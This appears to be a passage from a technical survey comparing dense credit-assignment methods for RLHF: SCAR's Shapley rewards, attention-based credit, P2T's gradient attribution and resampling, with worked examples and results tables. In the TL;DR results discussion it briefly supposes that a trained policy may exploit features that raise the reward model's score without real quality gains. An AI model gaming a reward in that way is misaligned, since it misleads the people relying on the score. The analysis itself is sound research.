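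Cao and colleagues claim that a policy is optimal under SCAR's reward exactly when it is optimal under the sparse reward. Their proof relies on the fact that the unit values add up to the response's original score, so any mixture of SCAR's reward and the sparse reward adds up to that score too. The drift penalty is the same in both cases. Every complete response therefore has the same total under either scheme, so each policy's expected total is also unchanged, and the same policies are optimal.

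This argument is sound as long as training doesn't discount later rewards, and Cao and colleagues used no discount. It rules out one danger of dense rewards, that a policy might collect many small rewards while its responses get worse overall. But it is no reason to prefer Shapley values, because it would also apply if the score were divided equally, divided at random or assigned entirely to the first token.

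Cao and colleagues also describe their reward as potential-based shaping, a stronger property. The idea comes from a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell. A designer chooses a function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at every step. In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far. From any point to the end of the response, the added terms sum to the final potential minus the current one. If the final potential is always zero, this sum is the same whatever the policy writes next, so the ranking of possible next tokens stays the same at every point in the response.

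To fit this form, SCAR's potential would have to be the credit assigned so far, returning to zero at the end. That works only if a unit's credit does not depend on anything written after it. Suppose a policy has written "superb" and can continue with "moving" or with a detail about the plot. The reward model scores the detail at 1.5 on its own and the detail and "superb" together at 4.0.

| Second unit | Score of second unit alone | Score of full response | SCAR reward for "superb" | SCAR reward for second unit |
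|---|---|---|---|---|
| "moving" | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Plot detail | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.75 | 1.25 |

"Superb" gets a reward of 1.75 in one response and 2.75 in the other, although the text up to that point is identical. No function of the text so far can produce both numbers, so SCAR's reward is not potential-based. Scoring the blank text at its true 0.5 would lower all four rewards by 0.25, so the two rewards for "Superb" would still differ.

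This affects training because PPO evaluates each token by the rewards from that token onward. It assumes that later choices can't affect earlier rewards, which is normally true. After "superb", the reward is 1.75 for "moving" and 1.25 for the plot detail, so PPO tends to reinforce "moving", even though the detail makes the better response. The detail's advantage is in the reward for "superb", which PPO doesn't count towards the later choice. Mixing in some of the sparse reward narrows the gap, but with α = 0.8 "moving" still gets 2.1 and the detail 1.8. The detail scores higher only when α is below 0.5.

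Equal totals therefore guarantee that the two rewards have the same best policy, but not that PPO will move towards it. SCAR may still be worth using if its rewards are much less noisy than a single reward at the end. Cao and colleagues don't measure how often the two rewards would favour different tokens, so we have to judge from the training results whether it is.

Koo and colleagues also claim that their reward is potential-based, and their proof has the same gap. Their potential is a running sum of token scores, but each score comes from the finished response and so depends on later text. The proof also covers the raw scores of any additive explanation method, whereas their training used softmax shares of the reward. Because these shares add up to one, the equal-totals argument still supports their conclusion for the method they used. It wouldn't support the same conclusion for raw LIME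 scores, because these needn't add up to the response's score, and the difference can vary from one response to the next.

RED does have the stronger property. It gives each token the change in score between successive prefixes, using the score of the text so far as its potential. But it depends on scores for unfinished responses, which Nikulkov found to be close to chance in ordinary reward models.

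### Attention-based credit and uniform spreading

Cao and colleagues compare SCAR with two ways of dividing the score that need less computation, both of which Chan and colleagues had tested in 2024. The first, attention-based credit, is Chan and colleagues' own method. Reward models are usually transformers, networks in which each layer computes attention weights that control how much information one token's position takes from the others. Chan and colleagues take the final layer's weights at the position that produces the score, average them over the layer's attention heads, and rescale them to add up to one across the response. Each token's credit is its weight times the response's score. The reward model computes these weights anyway, so the method adds almost no computation.

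Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the full score. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that good and bad passages can therefore receive the same treatment. Cao and colleagues add that attention isn't designed to measure contributions, and that the final layer's weights miss the processing in earlier layers. In their example review, attention-based credit gives a large reward to the final full stop and almost nothing to the important words before it.

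The second baseline, uniform spreading, gives every token an equal share of the score, and this alone can make training more stable. Chan and colleagues trained a model to write positive film reviews and varied the required length from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. More of the sparse-reward runs failed as the reviews got longer, while the runs with dense rewards, including uniform spreading, stayed stable at every length. Koo and colleagues' experiments did not include a comparison with uniform spreading.

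### Results on three tasks

Cao and colleagues trained policies with PPO on three tasks, starting every method from the same fine-tuned model and averaging results over five random seeds. In the first task, IMDB, GPT-2 small had to continue film reviews positively in 16 to 24 tokens, and a sentiment classifier provided the reward. In the second, TL;DR, Pythia-1B had to summarise Reddit posts in up to 53 tokens. The reward model was the same size and agreed with human preferences on about 74% of validation pairs. The third task used the helpfulness half of Anthropic's HH data, with responses of up to 256 tokens. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same OpenLLaMA family that Koo and colleagues used, and the 3-billion-parameter reward model was also the same as theirs.

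The table gives average reward-model scores on test prompts.

| Task | Sparse reward | Uniform | Attention-based | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | 8.48 ± 1.60 | 9.27 ± 0.00 |
| TL;DR | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 2.85 ± 0.21 | 4.35 ± 0.11 |
| HH | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 | 6.59 ± 0.01 | 7.31 ± 0.01 |

SCAR has the highest average on every task. The comparison with uniform spreading is the most informative because it separates the effect of giving rewards earlier from the effect of placing them better. On IMDB, uniform spreading achieves about a third of SCAR's improvement over the sparse reward. On TL;DR it achieves almost none, and on HH it does worse than the sparse reward. Earlier rewards alone therefore can't explain most of SCAR's gains.

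Cao and colleagues also used language models to compare the policies' outputs. On TL;DR, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose SCAR's summaries over the sparse-reward policy's 61.2% of the time, and over the attention-based policy's 60.3% of the time. On the instruction-following task, GPT-4 Turbo chose SCAR's responses 56.3% of the time against the sparse-reward policy and 54.9% against the attention-based policy. Each comparison used about 1,000 outputs, so the margin of sampling error is roughly three percentage points either way. All four results exceed 50% by more than that, though the margin doesn't include variation between training runs.

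On TL;DR, the win rates are much lower than the reward scores imply. SCAR leads the sparse reward by 2.75 points, which corresponds to a preference rate of about 94% under the Bradley-Terry model. The judge preferred SCAR only 61.2% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.46 points. The reward model may exaggerate differences in quality, or SCAR may have found features that raise the reward model's score but don't appeal to the judge. A better-directed reward makes rewarded features easier to learn, whether or not the judge favors them. On HH the two measures are much closer. SCAR's lead of 0.38 points predicts a preference rate of 59%, and the judge's rate is 56.3%.

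The baselines' relative results also differ across papers. On HH, Cao and colleagues found that attention-based credit scored lower than the sparse reward (6.59 against 6.93). Chan and colleagues had found the opposite using the same reward model and the same family of policies. Their average training rewards were 6.55 for attention and 5.78 for the sparse reward, and their uniform baseline reached 6.44. Koo and colleagues also got higher test scores with attention than with the sparse reward. These reversals are about as large as SCAR's lead on HH, or larger, which suggests that details of the training setup matter as much as the choice of method.

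Cao and colleagues switched to a different codebase for TL;DR because they had trouble reproducing earlier results. Chan and colleagues, who used the much larger GPT-J model, had found almost no difference between methods on this task. Attention-based credit scored 9.18, while the sparse reward and uniform spreading both scored 9.03. SCAR's largest gain is thus on a task where a different setup left little room for improvement.

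The error figures also need some caution. On IMDB, SCAR's 9.27 is well within the range of the attention-based result, 8.48 ± 1.60. A spread of 0.00 across five reinforcement-learning runs of a 7-billion-parameter model is surprisingly small, and Chan and colleagues reported ±0.14 for the sparse reward on the same task.

The experiments lack an obvious baseline, the plain occlusion score. Removing each phrase once would need far fewer altered texts than computing Owen values, and would also produce both positive and negative rewards. The experiments support dividing the score according to content, but without this comparison they don't show that averaging over many coalitions is worth the extra computation.

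### Reward per GPU hour

On TL;DR, 1,000 training steps on a single Nvidia A100 took 48 GPU hours with tokens as units and 7 with phrases. The two versions reached similar rewards after the same number of steps, so using smaller units brought no visible benefit in this case. Cao and colleagues compared only one run of each because repeating the token-level version would have taken too much compute.

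When reward is plotted against GPU time, token-level SCAR falls behind attention-based credit, while phrase-level SCAR does better than all the baselines. This is the strongest practical argument for using phrases, but it rests on one run per method, with short summaries, a small policy and a small reward model. The ranking could change with longer responses or a reward model much larger than the policy, because almost all of SCAR's extra compute goes to reward-model calls.

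### Does word order spoil the game?

In *ShapE-GRPO*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) object to using Shapley values for the tokens of a response. They study models that offer several suggestions at once, such as places to visit near Seattle, and score a list by its best item. If the user would rate three suggestions 5, 4 and 3, the list scores 5, and GRPO reinforces all three equally. Shapley values divide the 5 into 2.5, 1.5 and 1.0. Shuffling the suggestions doesn't change the score, so it makes sense to treat them as a set.

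A cooperative game needs one value for each set of players, but the same set of words can have different values depending on their order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words but make different claims, and a reward model could score them very differently. Ai and colleagues argue that Shapley credit depends on order when the players are tokens but not when they are whole suggestions, so suggestion-level credit keeps all of the Shapley value's attractive properties. They therefore make each suggestion a player and give any accompanying explanation the full reward of the list.

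SCAR fixes the word order in advance. Its players are words in particular positions, such as "dog" in first place and "man" in third, and blanks hold the places of missing words. Each coalition therefore corresponds to exactly one text, which has one score. The orders in the Shapley formula are orders of filling in the blanks, so they never rearrange the sentence. The four properties require only that each coalition has one score, so they also hold for SCAR's game, provided the Shapley values are exact and the empty text is set to zero.

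The reply answers the formal objection but only part of the practical one. SCAR can't assign credit to the arrangement of units. If a response has good sentences in a confusing order, SCAR spreads the resulting drop in score over the sentences, and no unit's reward indicates that they should be reordered. Also, removing half the words from a sentence leaves text that hardly anyone would write, unlike removing one suggestion from a list, which leaves an ordinary shorter list.

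Shapley values average over all joining orders, including those that add a conclusion before its premises, but a policy always writes from left to right. Using only the writing order would give "superb" 2.5 and "moving" 0.5. If the later text were cut off when scoring each prefix, this would be RED's rule applied to larger units, and it would restore the potential-based guarantee. But the method would again depend on scores for unfinished responses, and the first of two equally good compliments would get most of the credit.

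Lists of suggestions also have this last problem. A model writes its third suggestion with the first two already in its context, and a suggestion rated 5 gets a credit of 5 on its own but only 2.5 if an equally good one follows. Ai and colleagues' method still did better than GRPO in their main experiments. On DS-1000, a set of data-science coding problems, it produced at least one working solution for 51.0% of problems, compared with 46.5% for GRPO. Their main comparison has no run with Shapley credit for tokens or phrases, so it doesn't test whether order dependence hurts training.

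## Replacing one token with a null token, and the gradient shortcut (P2T)

Process-to-Token attribution (P2T) estimates how far a response's score falls when a null token replaces one token. This is a simpler quantity than the contributions SCAR measures. SCAR also has to score many altered copies of a response, while P2T scores none. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, use these estimates to turn the step scores of a process reward model into a reward for every token.

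### A token's influence on its step

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table. Let E be the embeddings of a text and R(E) the reward model's score for it. P2T defines the influence of token i as

Iᵢ = R(E) − R(E with the null token's embedding at position i).

This is the occlusion score from the first section, with a null token as the replacement. Wu and colleagues use the reward model's padding token.

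A process reward model scores each reasoning step from the text up to the end of that step, and P2T measures a token's influence only on the score of its own step. Later steps therefore can't change the token's credit, whereas SCAR's credit for "superb" depended on the text the policy generated next. But P2T misses delayed effects. If a token in step 2 introduces an error that doesn't lower the score until step 5, the token's measured influence doesn't include that drop.

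### Estimating every influence from one gradient

Computing exact influences requires scoring one altered text per token. P2T avoids this by using the gradient, which measures how quickly the score would change if each number in each token's embedding changed slightly. A single backward pass computes the gradient for all the tokens.

To derive the estimate, imagine moving token i's embedding in a straight line from its actual value eᵢ to the null token's embedding e∅, with everything else fixed. Let g(t) be the score after a fraction t of the journey:

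g(t) = R(E with eᵢ + t(e∅ − eᵢ) at position i).

The exact influence is g(0) − g(1). Now assume that the score keeps changing at the rate it has at the start, so that g(1) ≈ g(0) + g′(0). By the chain rule, this starting rate is the gradient multiplied by the direction of travel:

g′(0) = ∇ᵢR · (e∅ − eᵢ),

where ∇ᵢR is the part of the gradient that belongs to token i, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Substituting this gives P2T's estimate:

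Iᵢ ≈ ∇ᵢR · (eᵢ − e∅).

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, (2, 1) for the token and (0, 0.5) for the null token, and the gradient were (0.3, −0.2). The difference between the embeddings would be (2, 0.5), so the estimated influence would be 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Every token's replacement starts from the same unaltered text, so one forward and one backward pass are enough for a whole step. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* had earlier introduced the same approximation for language models, to estimate the effect of swapping activations, the numbers a network computes in its intermediate layers. Unlike the methods in the previous two sections, P2T needs access to the reward model's internals, so it won't work with a service that returns only scores.

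### When the starting slope is misleading

The estimate is exact only if the score changes at a constant rate between the original token and the null token. Suppose the score is tanh(z), a curve that is steep near zero and flattens towards 1 and −1, and that replacing a token moves z from 3 to 0. The true drop is tanh(3) − tanh(0) = 0.995. But the slope at z = 3 is 1 − tanh²(3) = 0.0099, so the estimate is 3 × 0.0099 = 0.030, about 3% of the true effect.

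The estimate can also be too large. If the replacement moves z from 0 to −3, the true drop is again 0.995, but the slope at z = 0 is 1, so the estimate is 3.0.

When a reward model's output has a fixed range, such as the probability that a step is correct, the output flattens out like this when the model is very confident. P2T is partly protected because it uses only each token's share of the total influence in its step, and the shares don't change if the flattening shrinks every estimate by the same factor. But the shares can still be wrong. Suppose replacing token A moves z from 3 to 0 and replacing token B moves it from 3 to 1.5.

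| | Token A | Token B | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True influence | 0.995 | 0.090 | 92% | 8% |
| Estimated influence | 0.030 | 0.015 | 67% | 33% |

The order is right, but B's share is four times too large.

Flattening inside the network is a more serious problem because it may affect some tokens and not others. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found it in attention weights, which flatten out near 0 and 1. The gradient for a component can then be close to zero even when replacing that component would change the output substantially. They also found that when a component affects the output through two routes that nearly cancel, a small error in the estimate for one route can make the combined estimate far too small.

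Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking components by the size of their estimates and then measuring the top ones exactly. With P2T, this would mean actually replacing a few top-ranked tokens per step. Doing so would reveal estimates that are too high, but a token whose estimate is wrongly near zero would not be measured. To look for such misses, Kramár and colleagues replace random groups of the remaining components.

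Another option is to improve the estimate itself. Taylor's theorem gives the error in terms of the displacement δ = e∅ − eᵢ:

true influence − estimate = −½ δᵀHδ − (higher-order terms),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. The leading error grows with the square of the distance between the two embeddings, and swapping a word for a padding token isn't a small move. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add this second-order term to the estimate, and also compare its size with the first-order estimate as a warning sign. In the tanh example, the second-order term is about three times the estimate, and Zhang and Wang treat even a ratio near 1 as unreliable.

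The table applies several corrections to the same example.

| Method | Estimated drop |
|---|---|
| Slope at the start (P2T) | 0.030 |
| Slope at the start plus the second-order term | 0.118 |
| Slope halfway along the path | 0.542 |
| Average of the slopes at one quarter and three quarters of the way | 0.960 |
| Exact replacement | 0.995 |

Averaging slopes along the path, known as integrated gradients, works well here. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) also found that gradients taken halfway along the path came closer to the true effect when internal activations were swapped. But each token has its own path, so these corrections need separate passes for each token, while exact replacement needs only one forward pass per token. Moving all the tokens towards the null token together would need few passes, but it would divide the effect of blanking the whole step among the tokens instead of measuring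 each token's influence on its own.

### How accurate is the estimate on real models?

Wu and colleagues don't compare their estimates with exact replacement in either the paper they presented at CVPR in June 2026 or their October revision, and neither version has an appendix. The comparison would be fairly easy to run on a sample of a few hundred steps and would show how often the shortcut picks the wrong tokens.

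The best available measurements of the gradient shortcut's error concern internal activations of language models. Zhang and Wang compared first-order estimates with exact swaps for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of true effects. In GPT-2, the estimate for one attention head was 4.4 times too small, which moved the head from 7th place by true effect to 27th. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak correlation between estimates and exact effects (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the exact effects.

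These results don't transfer directly to P2T, because neither study looked at reward models or replaced token embeddings. But there is no obvious reason to expect P2T to be more accurate. A change to an embedding passes through every layer, so it can encounter a flat or sharply curved region in at least as many places.

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) offer a closer comparison in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*. Their method, OAR, weights each token of a mathematical solution by how much it affects the policy's own probabilities for the final answer. One version replaces each token with a padding token and measures the change in those probabilities. The other adds a little random noise to the embeddings and uses a gradient to estimate which tokens matter. Neither version uses a reward model to score the altered text. The table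 shows average scores on maths benchmarks after training.

| Starting model | GRPO | Random token weights | OAR, gradient | OAR, exact replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.3 | 51.1 | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.3 | 56.8 | 59.2 | 59.5 |

OAR's gradient version achieved about four-fifths or more of the gain from exact replacement, and took 1.4 times as long per token as GRPO, compared with 4.2 times for exact replacement. In a separate test, the researchers replaced a token with the policy's second choice, had the policy finish the solution again, and checked whether a correct answer became wrong. Exact replacement was better at finding the tokens that mattered in this test. These results suggest that rough token weights can be almost as useful for training as more accurate ones. They are weaker evidence about P2T's own error, because OAR's gradient version doesn't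 estimate the effect of the padding replacement.

### From influence to reward

P2T doesn't use the influences directly as rewards. In the October revision, each token's share is the absolute value of its influence divided by the total for the step:

wᵢ = |Iᵢ| / Σⱼ |Iⱼ|.

The token then receives the full reward of its step, Rₛ, plus a bonus in proportion to its share:

reward for token i = Rₛ + η · wᵢ · Rₛ,

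where η sets the strength of the bonus and is 0.5 by default. Take a step of three tokens with a reward of 0.8.

| Share of influence | Calculation | Token reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 | 1.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 | 0.84 |

Wu and colleagues keep the full step reward in the formula to limit the damage from noisy estimates. They then add each token's reward to the advantage that GRPO computes from the correctness of the final answer. If half the responses in a group are correct, and correct and incorrect responses receive outcome rewards of 1 and −1, their advantages are also 1 and −1. When the step above occurs in an incorrect response, its tokens have advantages of 0.04, −0.08 and −0.16. Training then slightly reinforces the first token and discourages the other two, even though the reward model scored the whole step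 favorably.

The three token rewards add up to 2.80, much more than the step's reward of 0.8. For a step of T tokens, the total is Rₛ × (T + η), so a 30-token step with the same reward would total 24.4. (In the CVPR version, Wu and colleagues write that the token rewards sum exactly to the original reward, but the formula there also gives every token the full reward.) SCAR's argument that the best policy stays the same relied on the token rewards adding up to the original reward, so it doesn't apply to P2T.

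If PPO used these rewards, the policy could get more reward by padding good steps with extra words, because PPO credits a token with the rewards that come after it. P2T largely avoids this incentive by adding each reward only to its own token's advantage. Long steps can still have more weight in the update because they contain more tokens.

In long steps, the bonus also becomes very small for most tokens. If one token in a 100-token step has 20% of the influence and the others share the rest equally, that token receives 0.88 and each of the others about 0.803. Wu and colleagues describe steps of hundreds or even thousands of tokens, so most tokens would receive almost exactly the plain step reward.

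### Discarding the sign

The shares use absolute values, so the formula does not account for whether a token raised or lowered the score. Suppose the three tokens above have influences of 0.30, 0.15 and −0.05. The third token lowered the score, yet it receives 0.84, more than the step's own reward. The problem is worse in a bad step, where the token that raised the score most can receive the largest penalty.

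Wu and colleagues also tried a signed version, which adds the bonus for helpful tokens and subtracts it for harmful ones:

signed reward = Rₛ + η · sign(Iᵢ) · wᵢ · |Rₛ|.

| Influence | Magnitude, Rₛ = 0.8 | Signed, Rₛ = 0.8 | Magnitude, Rₛ = −0.8 | Signed, Rₛ = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.04 | 1.04 | −1.04 | −0.56 |
| 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.92 | −0.92 | −0.68 |
| −0.05 | 0.84 | 0.76 | −0.84 | −0.84 |

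The signed rewards make more sense in both steps, but the October revision reports that they did worse in training, with an average score of 52.6 against 53.8 for the magnitude version. Wu and colleagues suggest that positive and negative terms may not balance within a step. Estimation errors could also contribute. If the gradient estimate has the wrong sign for an influential token, the signed version moves that token's reward in the wrong direction, while the magnitude version is unaffected.

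However, the two versions of the paper describe this comparison differently, so it isn't certain what it tested. The CVPR version reports 52.6 for the ordinary gradient estimate and 53.8 for integrated gradients. It computes the shares with a softmax of the signed influences, so a token that lowers the score gets a smaller share than one that raises it. The October revision reports the same two figures for signed and magnitude-based rewards, and describes only the ordinary gradient estimate.

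The main results are also identical on the benchmarks both versions list, although the reward formulas differ. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the CVPR version multiplies the token rewards by 0.1 before adding them to the advantage, while the revision multiplies them by 1.0. If the CVPR description is correct, the one-pass shortcut scored 52.6, and the main result needed a slower estimate. The evidence that magnitude works better than sign is therefore weak until someone repeats the comparison.

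### Training results

Wu and colleagues tested P2T mainly on mathematical reasoning, using step scores from the process reward model ReasonFlux-PRM-7B. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over seven benchmarks. Qwen3-1.7B appears twice because it can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with P2T |
|---|---|---|---|
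| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 | 48.0 | 53.8 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.8 | 26.4 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.8 | 50.4 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 63.3 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, non-thinking | 40.0 | 47.8 | 53.0 |

P2T scored higher than GRPO on every benchmark for every model. The gain was particularly large on AIME24, a set of competition problems, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 28.8 to 40.3. Wu and colleagues also compared P2T with two other sources of token rewards, using a model trained on maths and code. P2T averaged 40.7. SPRO, which derives rewards from the policy's own probabilities, averaged 38.4, and PRIME, which trains a reward model alongside the policy, averaged 36.0.

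Plain GRPO uses only the correctness of the final answer, so part of P2T's lead comes from having a second judge. An ablation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B separates this effect from that of the token-level influence bonus. Giving every token the reward of its step raised the average from 48.0 to 50.6, and adding the bonus raised it to 53.8. By this measure, the bonus accounts for 3.2 of the 5.8 points gained.

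That is a surprisingly large effect for a bonus that is tiny for most tokens in a long step. The results for different bonus strengths (η) are also hard to explain. The average was 50.6 with no bonus, 53.5 at η = 0.25, 53.8 at 0.5, 53.4 at 0.75 and 53.2 at 1.0. Wu and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to the choice of η, but if well-placed bonuses help this much, it is odd that quadrupling the bonus changes almost nothing. The P2T experiments don't include a run with random shares, which would show whether the placement matters. OAR's experiments included a similar control, in which random weights brought no gain. Wu and colleagues also report no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much of a one-point difference is noise.

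The choice of reward model matters about as much as the choice of method. P2T averaged 52.4 with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 50.0 with Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model. The Skywork average was lower than the one achieved with ReasonFlux's step scores and no token-level bonus. P2T also did no better than GRPO in Hu and colleagues' experiments, described in the first section, although those used open-ended instructions and a different kind of reward.

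### Which null token works best?

P2T's definition depends on the null token, so Wu and colleagues tried four options, again training Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Null token | Average score after training |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8 |
| Mean of all embeddings in the vocabulary | 52.5 |
| Vector of zeros | 51.4 |
| End-of-turn token | 50.3 |

The worst null token scored slightly below the 50.6 from step rewards alone, so a poor choice can cancel the benefit of the bonus.

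Wu and colleagues explain the ranking by how neutral each option is to the reward model. Their padding token also marks document boundaries in pre-training, so the model was trained on it, but it almost never appears inside a response and carries little meaning there. The end-of-turn token signals that a response is complete, which is closely tied to what the reward model scores, so inserting it adds information instead of removing it. The zero vector and the vocabulary mean carry no such signal, but they were never inputs during training, and Wu and colleagues suggest this may make the first-order estimate less reliable.

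This explanation fits exact replacement better than it fits the shortcut. P2T never gives the null token to the reward model. It takes the gradient at the original text and uses the null embedding only to set the direction and size of the hypothetical change, so an unfamiliar null embedding can't produce a strange score. It could still make the linear estimate a poor approximation of exact replacement, but only comparing the two could confirm that.

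Distance alone doesn't explain the ranking either. The vocabulary mean has the smallest average squared distance to the embeddings in the vocabulary, so if only distance mattered, it should have done at least as well as the padding token. The CVPR version gives another reason for choosing padding, which is that many models' attention skips padding tokens. This can't affect the shortcut, because the gradient is computed with every token still in place.

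The four scores measure how well the policy performed after training, not how accurately P2T attributed the reward. A null token might produce better training results because its errors happen to favour useful tokens, or because it spreads the bonus more evenly. Testing the attributions themselves would require exact replacements for each null token, or texts where the researchers already know which token changed the reward model's score.

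## Replacing text with plausible alternatives

P2T's training results changed with the choice of null token, and no token stands for "nothing here" in ordinary writing. Resampling avoids the problem by using real words. A language model proposes substitutes that fit the surrounding text, the reward model scores the response with each one in place, and the unit's credit is the original score minus the average:

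credit of unit i = r(x, y) − Σᵤ p(u | surrounding text) · r(x, y with u in place of unit i),

where p(u | surrounding text) is the probability the language model gives to substitute u. One can sum over all the likely candidates, or draw a sample of them and take a plain average.

### Origins in text classification

Two papers from 2020 introduced the method for text classifiers. One of them, *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020), addresses the problem that deleting words can make a sentence ungrammatical. If a sentiment classifier treats broken sentences as negative, deleting almost any word from "It's a masterpiece" makes its prediction less positive, while deleting words from a negative review changes nothing. The occlusion scores would then reflect the classifier's reaction to bad grammar and reveal little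 about which words carry the sentiment. Harbecke and Alt instead drew 100 replacements per word from BERT, a language model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides, and subtracted the average prediction for these replacements from the original prediction.

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) sums over candidate replacements instead of sampling them. Its opening example is "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rates 97.9% likely to be positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 89.0%, so the comma looks important. Replacing it with "a" gives 97.7%, and replacing it with "not" gives 45.7%, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.2% in that position, so it barely affects the average.

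Kim and colleagues tested the method on film reviews in which people had labelled individual words as positive, neutral or negative. Neutral words should get little credit, and their average score was 0.053 with resampling and 0.175 with padding. In another test, they replaced the highest-scoring words and measured how fast the classifier's confidence fell. The area under the confidence curve, where lower is better, was 0.497 for resampling and 0.528 for padding. The difference is small, and the test is slightly biased toward resampling because the test also draws its replacements from BERT.

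Harbecke and Alt mainly show that resampling gives different results from deletion. The correlation between the two was 0.60 on judging whether one sentence implies another, 0.52 on film reviews and 0.25 on judging whether sentences are grammatical. They point out that there is no general way to evaluate explanations, so the correlations don't establish which method is right.

### Predictable words get little credit

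Sampling replacements from a language model can understate the importance of predictable tokens. A token's credit is the probability of drawing a different token times the average score drop when that happens. If the model returns the original token 90% of the time, and any other token lowers the score by 4, the credit is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. A word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a response and still get little credit because the surrounding text makes it easy to guess.

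The table shows how quickly the credit shrinks. It also gives the standard deviation of the scores at that position, which Harbecke and Alt propose as a measure of how sensitive a model is to what appears there.

| Chance of drawing the original token | Credit | Standard deviation | Credit if the original is excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 0.4 | 4.0 |

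The standard deviation shrinks more slowly, so it is better at identifying decisive words that are easy to predict. But it doesn't depend on which token the response actually contains, so it can't show whether that token raised or lowered the score. Excluding the original token removes the shrinkage altogether, but the remaining candidates may be very unlikely under the language model, which brings back some of the unnatural text that resampling was meant to avoid.

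Credit therefore depends on the language model as well as on the model being explained. In Kim and colleagues' examples, the words "film" and "movie" scored 0.256 and 0.631 when ordinary BERT was the language model. After they trained BERT further on film reviews, the scores fell to 0.007 and 0.321, although the classifier had not changed. They count this as an improvement, reasonably, since neither word expresses an opinion. However, a better language model would also assign higher probability to many instances of "not", which would lower their credit in the same way.

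The choice of alternatives can also reverse the sign of a word's credit. In a negative review that called a film a "bit" disappointing, Kim and colleagues found that "bit" made the review less negative. The likely substitutes in their method included stronger words such as "very". Replacing "bit" with padding did not reveal this effect. The result is useful, but it describes "bit" relative to those substitutes. If the language model had proposed "tiny bit", "bit" would have looked harsher.

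No published study appears to have applied token-level resampling of this kind to a language reward model. The closest method is probably P2T from Wu and colleagues, which uses a single fixed replacement. Anyone adapting resampling to reward models would have to decide whether to average raw scores or preference rates. If half the substitutes leave the score unchanged and half lower it by 8, the average drop is 4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, a judge would prefer the altered text to the original 50% of the time when the score is unchanged and almost never when it falls by 8. The average preference rate is then 25%, which corresponds to a drop of only 1.1. Averaging raw scores therefore gives rare, large drops much more weight than averaging preference rates does.

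### Keeping or regenerating the later text

The methods so far replace a unit and leave the later text unchanged. Another method keeps the text up to a token, samples many new endings from the policy, and averages their scores. This average estimates the expected final score, and a token's credit is how much it changes that expectation. Nikulkov trained reward models to predict the same expected score partway through a response.

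Keeping the original ending after a substitution can give a different result from letting the policy write a new one. Suppose a user asks about an unsafe bridge, and the policy writes "The bridge is not safe, so nobody should cross it", which scores 4.0. The policy was equally likely to write "quite" in place of "not". Swapping in "quite" and keeping the ending produces a contradiction that scores −1.0. Letting the policy continue from "quite" produces coherent but wrong answers that average 0.0, while continuations from "not" average 4.0.

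| Comparison | Calculation | Credit for "not" |
|---|---|---|
| In place, where the language model returns "not" 99% of the time | 4.0 − (0.99 × 4.0 + 0.01 × (−1.0)) | 0.05 |
| In place, always swapping in "quite" | 4.0 − (−1.0) | 5.0 |
| New endings, compared with the policy's average | 4.0 − (0.5 × 4.0 + 0.5 × 0.0) | 2.0 |
| New endings, compared with "quite" | 4.0 − 0.0 | 4.0 |

In-place resampling gives "not" almost no credit because the word can be inferred from the ending. The policy didn't have that ending when it chose the word, and the choice was worth two points, so the third row is the most relevant for training. The in-place swap is a more direct way to explain the score of a finished response, because scores from new endings also depend on how the policy tends to continue. If the policy usually corrects a certain mistake, new endings will give the mistake little blame even if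 the reward model penalises it heavily when it is left uncorrected.

Researchers have also used resampling to find the influential sentences in a chain of reasoning. *Thought Anchors* (2025) reports that, in two reasoning models, sentences containing plans or expressions of uncertainty had more influence than those containing calculations or recalled facts.

### Replay noise

To restart a response from the middle, researchers usually send the text so far back to the language model as a new prompt. This does not always restore the exact state the model was in, though researchers usually assume it does. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) tests that assumption. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. The order depends on which requests the hardware processes together and on whether the model reads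 a passage all at once or writes it token by token. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the endings then diverge.

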